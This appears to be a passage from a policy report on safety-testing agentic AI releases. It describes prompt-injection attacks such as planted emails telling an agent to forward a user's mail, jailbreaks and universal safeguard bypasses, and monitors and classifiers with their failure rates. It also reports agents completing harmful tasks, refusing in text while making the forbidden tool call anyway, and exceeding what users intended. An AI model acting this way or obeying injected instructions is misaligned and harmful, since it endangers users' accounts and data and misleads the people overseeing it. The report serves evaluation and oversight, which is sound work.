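There is some evidence from software engineering that better models need less help from their scaffolds, which would make testing a model only once safer over time. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared the strongest models in a minimal scaffold with the best agents that outside developers had built. The outside scaffolds helped most in late 2024, when they raised the average success rate on SWE-bench by almost 40%, and their advantage has since narrowed. AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less important, the benchmark had become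 too easy, or scaffold builders had not yet caught up with the newest models.

Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but found this only on the easier GAIA questions. On those questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model in the study, 13 for the mid-sized Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. The gap may have narrowed on the easier questions partly because a model that already scores over 80% in a plain loop has little room to improve. The CORE-Bench scores also go against the prediction, since the newest model gained the most.

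McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally scored higher and solved harder tasks when given large token budgets. AISI estimates that progress in hacking over the past year was about 60% faster when measured with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A developer who tests every new model with the same budget will therefore tend to underestimate each one by more than the last.

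Scaffolds seem to matter less than before on tasks a model can already do, but at least as much on tasks at the edge of its ability, which are the ones capability thresholds concern. Gundlach and colleagues caution that their data cannot show how scaffolds have changed over time, and nobody seems to have tested several generations of both models and scaffolds on the same set of hard tasks.

### How well equipped the original tests are

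So the quality of the first test is decisive, and developers differ greatly in what they report about it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, compared what eight developers had published about how they drew out the full abilities of their leading models in late 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all reported using tools in their cyber tests. Anthropic's testers had a terminal and flexible token limits, and Google DeepMind's testers made 10 to 50 attempts at each task. The institute found no mention of such methods from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. These five may have used some without reporting it, but outsiders have no reason to assume that their results cover tools added later.

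The chat assistant's April and June releases now look quite different. If the January testers gave the model a terminal and a competent loop, METR's result suggests that the company's own scaffold will add little on programming tasks, so a quick check in April might be enough.

Whether the January results still apply in June depends on how long the January runs were. The company can check whether they were long enough by using its own records to plot the model's success rate against the number of tokens used. If the curve was still rising when the runs stopped, the token budget limited the result, and the company needs longer tests before it allows users longer runs. If the curve had flattened, longer runs in that scaffold would probably add little. McFadyen and colleagues point out that a different scaffold might make the curve rise again, so a company that rebuilds its scaffold for long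 runs would have to repeat the check.

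## What new failures appear when a model can act

Even if the April tools add nothing to the chat assistant's scores on dangerous tasks, they let it do harm that it could not do in February, such as sending a scam email as well as writing it. The assistant also reads web pages and messages from strangers, some of whom will try to take control of it. Training the model to use the new tools may also weaken its earlier safety training.

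### Refusals in chat and in action

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models still refuse when they control a web browser. The researchers wrote 100 harmful tasks for a browser agent and paired each with a similar chat request. In one pair, the chat request was to write an email persuading someone to share their social security number, and the browser task was to write such an email to a named address. They ran eight leading models of 2024 in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold, mostly on imitation websites.

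GPT-4o attempted 12% of the harmful requests in chat and 74% as a browser agent. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 changed least, attempting 11% and 10% of the requests as agents, so a large gap was avoidable even with the models of that time.

Tools alone did not cause the gap. When the researchers gave the models dummy tools for tasks like sending email, but not the browser scaffold, the models refused about as reliably as in chat. Putting about 25,000 tokens of a web page before each chat request weakened only Gemini's refusals. Kumar and colleagues suspect that developers had not trained the models to refuse in complete agent set-ups, which combine tools with long inputs. If so, testing a model with a list of tools attached is a poor substitute for testing the finished agent.

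The study has clear limits. It counted attempts whether or not the agent succeeded, and its GPT-4o judge produced both false positives and false negatives. All the agent results come from one scaffold, because agents in the other scaffold the researchers tried failed some of the harmless check tasks.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) found a smaller gap. Its benchmark has 110 malicious tasks, such as ordering a fake passport, which an agent carries out with imitation tools. Some of these tasks have a matching chat request, which is similar but needs only a text answer. GPT-4o refused 73% of the chat requests and 50% of the agent tasks. The difference was about 7 percentage points for each of three Claude models, or roughly five tasks at most, since the comparison covered no more than 76.

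The benchmark's standard system prompt told the agent to use all necessary tools and not to ask the user questions, which may have discouraged refusals. Adding an instruction to refuse malicious requests raised GPT-4o's refusal rate on the agent tasks from 49% to 83%. A product team could therefore change how often its agent refuses by editing a few sentences of instructions, without changing the model's weights.

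The best criticism of such comparisons is that they can confuse inability with refusal. A chat model asked to send a threatening message may reply that it cannot send messages. That reply does no harm, but it doesn't show that the model objected to the threat, and the model may well comply once it has a tool for sending messages. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore counts a refusal only if the model declines because the request is harmful, and reports inability separately. It also warns that an agent that doesn't refuse isn't necessarily willing to comply.

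*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) measured how often five models made an unsafe tool call when given tools and a request matching one they had already refused in chat. The rate ranged from 11% to 54% across models. The models were mostly small and open, so this range may not apply to the strongest commercial models.

Some newer commercial models have a related fault, in which they refuse a request in text but make the forbidden tool call anyway. Kumar and colleagues had already seen a few examples in 2024. *Mind the GAP* (2026) measured the fault in six models, using requests designed to get around their safety training. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden tool call in 79% of the cases where it refused in text, compared with 7% for Claude. When the prompt stressed safety, Claude's rate fell to 1%. A reviewer who read only the text would have marked all these cases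 as safe.

### Newer models can get worse

A model's refusals can improve in chat without improving when it acts as an agent. xAI published results for two versions of Grok, five months apart, in its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). The ranges for Grok 4.1 cover its modes with and without extended reasoning. In the AgentDojo test, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

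| Test | Grok 4.1, November 2025 | Grok 4.20, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chat requests answered | 5% to 7% | 0% |
| AgentHarm tasks not refused | 4% to 14% | 30% |
| AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | 1% to 5% | 33% |

Someone who saw only the first row would have concluded that the newer model was safer. xAI changed the name of its measure, so it may have scored the two versions differently, but a rise from at most 5% to 33% is hard to explain by a scoring change. The company also found that Grok 4.20 follows system prompts more closely, which made it more vulnerable to prompts that encourage misuse and could explain part of the rise.

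A separate xAI audit, based on invented scenarios, had milder results. Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 14% of chat scenarios and 18% of agentic ones. Grok 4.1 cooperated in 33% of chat scenarios and 24% of agentic ones, so it did better as an agent. The size and even the direction of the gap between chat and agentic use depend on the test.

A scaffold can also make a model less capable and more dangerous at the same time. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared models with and without scaffolds built for scientific work. In one case, the DrugAgent scaffold reduced a model's accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, by 34 points and raised the success rate of harmful requests by 70 points. On a capability test, the scaffolded model would have looked less risky than the bare model.

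### Harm that nobody asked for

Agents also do damage when the user means well. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) describes a search for harmless-looking instructions that lead computer-using agents into harmful actions. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 30 of the most severe examples they had found with a smaller Claude model. Human reviewers confirmed unintended harmful behaviour in 57% to 67% of the examples, depending on the set. Because the researchers chose the worst examples, these figures don't measure how often agents cause harm in ordinary use, but they do show that a stronger model can share a weaker one's faults.

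*SEAM* (2026) tests agents on requests that look harmless until the agent reads a fact on another screen. On medical tasks, ten configurations of models from developers other than OpenAI and Anthropic took the harmful action in 20% to 95% of runs. The newest Claude and GPT models did far better across the whole test. Claude Opus 5.5, on a low reasoning setting, took no harmful actions and left 0.4% of its runs unfinished.

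GPT-6.1 Sol, on a high setting, also scored close to zero, taking harmful actions in 0.2% of runs. But it ran out of steps in 95% of runs, usually after revisiting the same pages repeatedly. A safety score means little without the completion rate, because an agent that rarely finishes any task will rarely finish a harmful one.

### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, file or message so that an agent will follow them. For example, a user might ask an agent to reply to some emails, one of which contains text telling it to forward the user's other mail to a stranger. The model receives the user's request and the emails as one long input and has to distinguish instructions from material it should only read. If it mistakes the attacker's text for a legitimate instruction, it acts on that text with the user's accounts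 and permissions.

A chat model can make the same mistake with text a user pastes in, but the usual result is a bad answer. An agent can delete files or spend money before the user sees anything.

Anthropic has published success rates for such attacks on its browser agent since the agent's first pilot, announced in August 2025 in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*. At that time, the company used 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. In November, it switched to an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. By 2026, no attack in an earlier test succeeded against newer models, so Anthropic replaced that test with a harder one using attacks from professional testers. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* gives the results.

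| Test | Model | Successful attacks without extra safeguards | Successful attacks with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude in the pilot | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| 2026 | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7%, with the safeguards of November 2025 |
| 2026 | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0%, with current safeguards |

The current safeguards use programs called probes to scan each page or message for likely attacks and warn the model. A separate model, called a classifier, then compares each action with what the user asked for and blocks any that don't match. With both in place, attacks on another recent model, Fable 5, succeeded 0.3% of the time, and Anthropic judged all the successful ones to be of low severity.

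The two rows for Opus 4.5 matter most for the dispute over reviews. In November 2025, the safeguards cut the attack success rate from 8.0% to 1.4%. When the same model was tested against the stronger attacks of 2026, 16.7% succeeded even with the best safeguards from that November, only about one percentage point less than with no safeguards. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic also changed the model's reasoning setting and how it graded attacks. Still, the November result was accurate when published, and anyone who relied on it the following year would have badly underestimated how often attacks succeeded, although the product had not changed. A capability result can also go out of date when someone builds a better scaffold, but here attackers are actively trying to defeat the safeguards that were tested.

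Anthropic ran these tests on its own product. The rates include only attacks that the model encountered, so an agent that happens to miss the malicious page doesn't count as having resisted it. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called the pilot the most open-eyed he had seen but thought the approach still seemed doomed to failure. He also doubts that ordinary users can make good decisions about the risks, which is a problem for any safeguard that asks the user to approve an action.

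Attacks also work on products in use. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reported that researchers had made Grok leak users' chats and other personal information, and that others had extracted a password from an inbox through Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attack on Grok still worked when the article appeared in August, although xAI had known about it since June.

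### What a success rate of 1% means

Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that a 1% attack success rate "still represents meaningful risk". The amount of harm depends on how often the agent encounters attacks.

The expected number of successful attacks in a month is *N* × *a* × *s*, where *N* is the number of tasks that month, *a* is the share of tasks in which the assistant encounters a hidden instruction, and *s* is the share of those attacks that succeed. Anthropic's figures are estimates of *s*. The company behind the chat assistant would have to estimate *a* from its own monitoring, and *a* could rise quickly if criminals found the assistant worth attacking.

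The table uses the chat assistant's million tasks a month and assumes that no person checks its actions. Its three success rates are the rate from Anthropic's pilot with safeguards, a round 1%, and the newest rate for Fable 5.

| Share of tasks that meet an attack | Attacks in a month | Successes at 11.2% | Successes at 1% | Successes at 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
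| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 11 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 112 | 10 | 3 |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 1,120 | 100 | 30 |

So at 1%, the company could expect anywhere from about one successful attack every ten months to 100 every month. The June release would probably move the company down the table even if the model resisted attacks as well as before, because an assistant that works for hours reads more pages in each task.

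The average also doesn't reflect how attackers behave. Someone trying to get into a particular person's account can keep sending messages. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and about 300 give a 95% chance. Real attempts aren't independent, which can make things worse. An average of 1% might mean that every attack works occasionally, or that one attack in a hundred works nearly every time. In the second case, an attacker who finds that attack can use it on thousands of users within hours if the company doesn't notice and block it first.

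Testers can miss attacks that rarely succeed. Even if none of 3,000 test attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 0.1%. At that rate, 1,000 attacks a month would lead to an average of one success a month, assuming criminals used nothing cleverer than the testers did.

### Search access can weaken refusals

Even harmless material from a search may change how a model behaves. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025, earlier titled "Safety Devolution") compared four small open models, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4o mini, each with and without search. The table shows how often they refused requests from one of the paper's two sets of harmful requests. The ranges cover two scaffolds for web search.

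| Model | No search | Wikipedia search | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 96% | 68% | 55% to 82% |
| Llama 3.2 | 98% | 86% | 88% |
| Gemma 3 | 98% | 79% | 78% to 83% |
| Mistral | 95% | 81% | 78% to 79% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96% | 85% | 85% to 89% |

In further tests with Llama, a single retrieved document caused most of the drop in refusals, and retrieving more documents added little. More accurate searches did not reverse the drop. Yu and colleagues suggest that an instruction to search and summarise leads the model to treat a harmful request as a research task. Reminders to consider ethics before searching and answering helped in most cases, but usually did not restore refusals to their original level.

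The study's main weakness is that a model can refuse less often without doing more harm. A judge model also rated the safety of each response from 1 to 5. GPT-4o mini's average fell only from 4.93 to between 4.73 and 4.78, so most of its answers were still safe when it did not refuse. Qwen's fell further, from 4.91 to between 4.14 and 4.27. The paper also claims that agents with search often behave less safely than models with their refusals removed. Its results on bias support this claim better than its results on harmful requests, where the models with their refusals removed usually refused least.

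Newer evidence doesn't settle whether search causes the problem. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) examines harmful requests on which a model chose to make a search call. GPT-4.1 did so 125 times, and a judge rated 43% of its responses as harmful. Because the study covers only these requests, they may be ones the model would have answered even without search.

### Training a model to act

Developers often fine-tune a model on examples of agents completing tasks. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min et al., 2025) tested the effect on five models, using harmless examples of web browsing or programming. All five completed more harmful tasks afterward. Llama 3.1 8B completed 62% of harmful web tasks, up from 24%, and refused 8%, down from 32%. Gemini 2.0 Flash completed 78% of harmful programming tasks, up from 50%, and refused 3%, down from 20%.

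Part of this increase is probably a gain in skill. Before the training, Llama could complete only 2% of one set of ordinary web tasks, so it would have failed at many harmful ones even if it had tried. The evidence is clearer for Qwen 2.5 7B, which completed 14% of the harmful web tasks before training and 57% afterwards, even though its refusal rate rose from 3% to 13%. A loss of refusals cannot explain that result. It better explains the results for Llama and Gemini, though the study does not separate its effect from that of greater skill.

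A test of general knowledge may not reveal a loss of safety. According to *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), models fine-tuned on several sets of agent data, including harmless ones, all did worse on four tests of safety and truthfulness, but their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, did not fall. Harmful behaviour in agent tasks, however, depended on the training data, so the general safety tests would have been a poor guide to how the models acted.

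These effects may be avoidable. Hahm and colleagues restored many refusals by adding a short, automatically chosen phrase to the start of the agent's responses, with little loss of performance on ordinary tasks. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) studied models fine-tuned on insecure code, which can make them misbehave in unrelated conversations. The models learned the task before they started to misbehave, so developers could stop training in time. With GPT-4o, a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misbehaviour and kept 97.7% of the task performance. The training data did not involve agents, so these remedies may work less well for them.

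A developer has to look for the problem before it can apply any of these remedies. OpenAI's exemption for fine-tuned models below its High threshold depends on whether capability has risen, so a model could lose many of its refusals and still qualify.

### What a capability evaluation would miss

A capability evaluation cannot detect lost refusals if testers follow OpenAI's practice of using a version of the model that almost never refuses. It would also miss prompt injection, because the testers give the model its instructions directly and nobody tries to hijack it. It would reveal an agent that harms a well-meaning user only if the testers also scored the damage done along the way. It would, however, detect the kind of change seen in Qwen, which did more harm because it had become better at its work.

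A safeguards evaluation of the finished assistant could catch all three failures that the capability evaluation misses. For the April release, the company could give the assistant harmful requests that the model had refused in chat and check both its tool calls and its replies. It could plant instructions in web pages, files and emails, using new attacks from people outside the product team. It could also set ordinary tasks in which the obvious action would hurt someone, and record how many the assistant finished. The company would need to run these tests with the real scaffold, system prompt and monitors, since each can change the result.

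The company should run the tests in April with the approval step switched off, as Anthropic did when it tested its pilot in autonomous mode. The company would then know before the June release how much safety it would lose if users no longer had that step to catch the assistant's mistakes. It would still need longer tests before the release, because OpenAI's long-running model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. It would also need to repeat the injection tests with newer attacks, even if it never changed the assistant again.

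## How developers have handled agentic releases so far

The company that wants to launch an agent usually also decides how thoroughly to test it and what to publish. The fullest public record is for OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which launched on 17 July 2025.

### ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent combined two earlier OpenAI products. Deep research could search many web pages and write a report on them, and Operator could click and type in a remote browser. OpenAI added a terminal with limited network access and links to outside accounts such as Google Drive. It also trained a new model for the product, in the same family as its reasoning model o3, so the case doesn't show what OpenAI would have done if it had only added tools.

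OpenAI repeated its standard tests for harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), factual errors and bias. It ran capability evaluations in all three areas of its Preparedness Framework. It also tested for risks specific to an agent, such as completing a purchase without asking. It compared the results with those of o3 and two versions of Operator, one running GPT-4o and the other running o3.

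| Test | ChatGPT agent | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|
| Safe replies to difficult requests about violent wrongdoing | 93% | o3: 84% |
| Safe replies to known jailbreaks about violence | 99.1% | o3: 99.5% |
| Factual errors on SimpleQA, a set of short questions | 8% | o3 with browsing: 5% |
| Asked for confirmation when it should have | 91% | Operator: 91% to 92% |
| Refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | 89% | Operator: 92% with GPT-4o, 98% with o3 |

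OpenAI traced some of the apparent factual errors to flaws in the answer key, which the agent's more thorough research had exposed.

In OpenAI's tests for harmful content and jailbreaks, ChatGPT agent was about as safe as o3, or safer. Only the agent-specific tests showed where it did worse than the o3 version of Operator. It refused fewer financial tasks, and in one test it resisted 67% of attempts to steal data through planted instructions, compared with 75% for Operator.

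In hacking, the agent did about as well as o3 and stayed below the High threshold. OpenAI had made its hacking challenges much harder since o3's launch, so it reran o3 on the new set for a fair comparison. Both models had a terminal with standard hacking tools, so o3 already had one of the agent's main new capabilities during the test. The result fits the view that testing a model early with good tools can cover tools added later.

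But OpenAI focused on runs without web browsing, because a model with a browser could look up published solutions. That makes sense for measuring a model's own skill, but a criminal can look up anything, so these scores show little about what the browser added.

### Why OpenAI rated the agent High for biology

The tools seemed to matter more in biology. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested a version of ChatGPT agent without the usual refusals. The agent performed roughly as well as o3 on tasks that gained little from combining many sources, and better on tasks that gained more. On ten questions that depended on searching the scientific literature, the agent got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5. Ten questions is a very small sample, and SecureBio had picked ones that o3 usually got wrong, which favours any other model in the comparison.

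SecureBio's work also shows how hard it can be to test a product from outside. Partway through testing, the agent stopped running long chains of searches and began answering after a single short step, apparently because the product had changed. Its scores on two sets of questions then fell below o3's.

Other results were mixed. The agent did no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments. It scored higher than any other OpenAI model at correcting faulty laboratory protocols, but lower than the experts. Seven outside specialists found it strong on biological knowledge but weaker on tasks that required it to act, partly because of incomplete responses and technical faults.

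OpenAI found no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the High rating anyway. Its previous models had already been close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several seemingly minor increases could together take a model across. Critics of materiality rules worry about this problem of small steps, which OpenAI addressed voluntarily in this case. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT agent was the first product OpenAI had classified as High for biological risk. OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same rating the following month.

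Because of the rating, OpenAI had to base its case for safety on safeguards and not just on a lack of dangerous capabilities. According to *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an outside commentary, this was the first time the company had done so.

### The safeguards and what testers found

OpenAI trained the model to refuse all requests for help with biological weapons and to give no detailed help with research that could contribute to them. Two monitors check all the agent's traffic. A fast classifier flags content about biology, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether the user may see it. In tests, the classifier found 96% of the biology-related content, and the reasoning model found 84% of the dangerous content in a deliberately difficult set. OpenAI also bans users who try to create a biological threat, and it invited selected researchers to look for jailbreaks for a reward.

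Other safeguards dealt with ordinary mistakes and hijacking. The agent asks before it completes a purchase or sends an email. On sensitive sites such as online banking, it pauses if the user stops watching. At launch, the terminal could fetch only images and certain datasets from the internet, and OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's memory so that attackers could not extract data from it.

OpenAI said that it might revisit the last two restrictions and the rule about watching. Lifting any of them would let the model do more without a change to its weights, and the July 2025 tests would no longer describe the product on sale. OpenAI would then have to decide whether to run a new review, even though it had not released a new model.

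OpenAI changed the product before launch in response to outside testing. Over four rounds, AISI found seven universal attacks (single techniques that bypass the safeguards on many different requests), and OpenAI patched them all. Sixteen people with doctorates relevant to biosafety submitted 179 results, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk. OpenAI either fixed these or decided after review that its policy allowed the content. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, found three partial weaknesses and warned that relying heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning could create a single point of failure.

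These findings are the strongest evidence in the case for a separate review, since a capability evaluation would not have produced them.

OpenAI also asked people without a background in biology to answer questions about making two biological agents, once with ordinary resources and once with ChatGPT agent as well. With ChatGPT agent, average scores rose from 45% to 51% on one quiz and fell from 38% to 37% on the other. The study was large enough to detect only a large effect, so it doesn't rule out a smaller one. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the early High rating and the extensive outside testing in *Risky Business* as practices for other developers to follow.

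### The record from 2024 to 2026

ChatGPT agent is not typical. The table compares it with other releases, including GPT-4.1, which was not an agent but improved at coding, a skill many agents depend on. An addendum is a supplement to an existing card.

| Release | Date | Model weights | What the developer published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's computer use | October 2024 | New version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Addendum to the model's card, at launch |
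| OpenAI's Operator | January 2025 | New model | System card, at launch |
| OpenAI's deep research | February 2025 | Early o3, tuned for browsing | System card, 23 days after launch |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | New model | No system card, but some test scores in May |
| OpenAI's Codex | May 2025 | Version of o3 tuned for programming | Addendum to o3's card, at launch |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | New model | System card, at launch |
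| Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, pilot | August 2025 | No new model announced | Attack success rates, in the announcement |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | October 2025 | New version of Gemini 2.5 Pro | Card for the agent |
| OpenAI's Atlas browser | October 2025 | No new model announced | No card of its own |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | New model | System card, at launch |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | Probably the same as GPT-5.4 Thinking | Card for GPT-5.4 Thinking only |
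| ChatGPT Work | July 2026 | New model, GPT-5.6 | Card for the model, on the same day |
| GPT-6 Astra, with a faster Codex scaffold | September 2026 | New model | System card, revised six days later |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, for Work and Codex | October 2026 | New model | Addendum to Astra's card |

Developers nearly always published a document of some kind with a new model. Atlas and GPT-5.4 Pro did not get their own cards. Anthropic published test results for its browser pilot without announcing a new model. The overall pattern suggests developers organise their reviews around models, but it would look the same if they reviewed every new scaffold and published only the reviews of models.

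ChatGPT Work shows how much a single product launch can now change. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) introduced it on 9 July as an agent that can work for hours across a user's apps and files. It can start tasks on a schedule or when an event occurs, and on a desktop computer it can click, type and move files in the background. Users choose when it must ask for approval. By contrast, automated tasks in Atlas tended to stop after a few minutes, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026).

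OpenAI published no separate card with the announcement, but its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), released the same day, covers several of the risks. The company tested whether the model asks for confirmation when it uses a computer, whether it overwrites a user's data, and whether it obeys instructions hidden in connected apps. It also reported that GPT-5.6 goes beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely.

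That last result is more worrying for an agent that works unattended for hours than for one that stops after every step. OpenAI's announcement describes a safeguard called auto-review, in which the company's most advanced models check important actions before they happen, but gives no figures for how many harmful actions it catches. Readers can therefore learn a good deal about the model from OpenAI's launch documents, but less about how well auto-review works.

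One model name can also refer to several sets of weights. In August, OpenAI updated the GPT-5.6 models in ordinary ChatGPT conversations but kept the July versions in Work and Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) labels the two versions by month and gives the new ones the same High ratings in biology and cybersecurity. Its test results are for the August versions, so a customer who wanted to assess ChatGPT Work that month had to use the July card.

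In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 3 September) together with an update to the Codex scaffold meant to make computer use faster. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. When a company releases a new model and a scaffold update at once, reviewing them together can be efficient, but the next scaffold update may arrive without a new model.

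OpenAI's October release, GPT-6.1 Terra, fits an intermediate approach. The company made the model available in Work and Codex but not in ordinary chat, so people could use it only through agent products. *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's index of safety documents, lists an addendum to Astra's card for Terra. An addendum lets a developer report what has changed without repeating the original assessment, which would suit many agentic releases, including those with no new weights.

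Some recent changes don't clearly belong in a model card. *ChatGPT workspace agents launch for business teams* (James, 2026) describes agents, launched by OpenAI in April 2026, that keep working while their users are offline and that a whole organisation can share. Anthropic extended Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, to phones and the web on 7 July, according to Collab365's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work agent for multi-hour projects*.

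### Most developers publish much less

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the most transparent companies. The 2025 AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, covers 30 products selected from 95 candidates for being highly autonomous, publicly available and useful for general tasks. Twelve are chat products, five are browser agents and 13 are platforms for automating business work. Seven of the researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each product, including eight about safety.

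Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on 30 agents under eight safety headings and found none for 135 of the 240 entries, or 56%. The share of entries with nothing public was 66% for business platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Claude Code was the only agent with public information under all eight headings. The agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had public information under only one.

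The four agents with their own system cards all came from companies that train their own models. Four may be too high a count, since the researchers write in their case study of ChatGPT agent that only that agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use have a dedicated card. The counts may differ because of how the researchers classified supplements and shared documents, such as the Codex addendum to o3's card.

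Developers did not reliably publish more safety information about their more autonomous agents. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that 13 of the agents reached what the researchers call frontier levels of autonomy, but that developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of them. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation or outside testing of Perplexity's Comet, which was at the top of the autonomy scale. HubSpot reported that an outside firm had tried to break into its Breeze agents, but it published neither the method nor the results.

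The researchers wrote "None" only when they could confirm that something did not exist, and "None found" when they had failed to find it. A developer marked "None found" may therefore have tested its agent without publishing the results.

### Deep research and GPT-4.1

OpenAI's deep research shows that a safety review can take place well before the public sees it. The company launched the product to its $200-a-month Pro subscribers on 2 February 2025 without a system card. In *We're in Deep Research*, Mowshowitz called this strongly against the spirit of AI companies' White House and Seoul commitments to publish safety information about significant new models. He also quoted Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, who regretted that the company had not even briefly discussed its testing.

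OpenAI promised to publish the system card for Deep Research when it extended access to the cheaper Plus plan. A petition, *Demand for Immediate Release of OpenAI's Deep Research System Card*, asked whether the company assumed that Pro users posed no risk. OpenAI published the card on 25 February, the day Plus users got access (Willison, 2025). Pro users, who had been using the product without a published card, could make 120 queries a month, compared with 10 for Plus users.

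OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) reports that the company carried out rigorous safety tests before the Pro launch. If so, critics were wrong to infer from the card's absence at launch that OpenAI had not tested the product. But as they pointed out, nobody outside the company could examine the results for 23 days, so the card came too late to help the first users decide whether to trust the product.

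The dispute over GPT-4.1 was about whether OpenAI should have published a system card at all. The company released the model to software developers in April 2025 and said it did not need a separate card because it was not a frontier model. However, the model was much better than GPT-4o at coding, a skill that agents use. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* reports a gain of 21.4 percentage points on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark.

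In May, OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and launched a public page of safety results. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* presents the page as a response to claims that the company was not taking safety seriously. VentureBeat reports that GPT-4.1 scored 0.23 on an academic jailbreak test, below o3 and the small model GPT-4o mini, but 0.96 on jailbreaks written by people. Developers had already been building products on the model for a month and would probably have wanted to know about the 0.23 score.

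OpenAI's answer is reasonable if a card exists only to report on the most dangerous models. It is less convincing if the card is also meant to help other companies build safe products, because a model far from the frontier can still be easy to misuse.

### The same model with more computing

OpenAI's Pro models come closest to a natural experiment in which the set-up gets stronger while the weights stay fixed. As with agentic releases, the question is whether an old test covers the new set-up. Pro models aren't agentic releases in themselves, though, since they use more computing on an answer without necessarily taking more actions.

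In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), Mahajan and a co-author complained that OpenAI had launched GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March with a system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking only. They had become interested in the subject while testing an earlier model on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, when they ran the Pro version by mistake. The run cost $6,000, and they noticed that Pro did considerably better than the version they had meant to test.

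They corrected the article after readers pointed them to earlier documents. In these, OpenAI had said that o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3 and that o3's system card contained the full safety details. It had also said that results from GPT-5's standard reasoning version were "strong proxies" for GPT-5 Pro's. However, OpenAI had tested GPT-5 Pro separately in biology, because GPT-5 was close to the High threshold there and extra computing could raise its scores.

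This rule is sensible because it puts the extra tests where a modest gain could change the decision, and it lets outsiders see why the developer skipped the others. OpenAI took the same approach to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. It generally relied on GPT-5.5's results and tested Pro separately where the Pro setting might materially affect the risk or the safeguards needed.

GPT-5.4 Pro is harder to judge. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the company had already put safeguards for High cyber capability on the standard model. A somewhat higher score for Pro would therefore not have required a new rating unless it approached Critical. Mahajan and the co-author doubted that OpenAI had tested Pro as fully as the standard model, but acknowledged that it could have run tests without publishing them. They also thought it highly unlikely that Pro posed a catastrophic risk.

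Brundage made the fairest criticism when o3-pro came out. He wrote that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because the results would probably differ little, it should just say so, which would have taken only a sentence or two.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and California's law

The first prominent dispute under SB 53 concerned safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for long programming tasks that OpenAI released with a system card in early February 2026. It was OpenAI's first launch with a High rating in cybersecurity. The company again assigned a High rating as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

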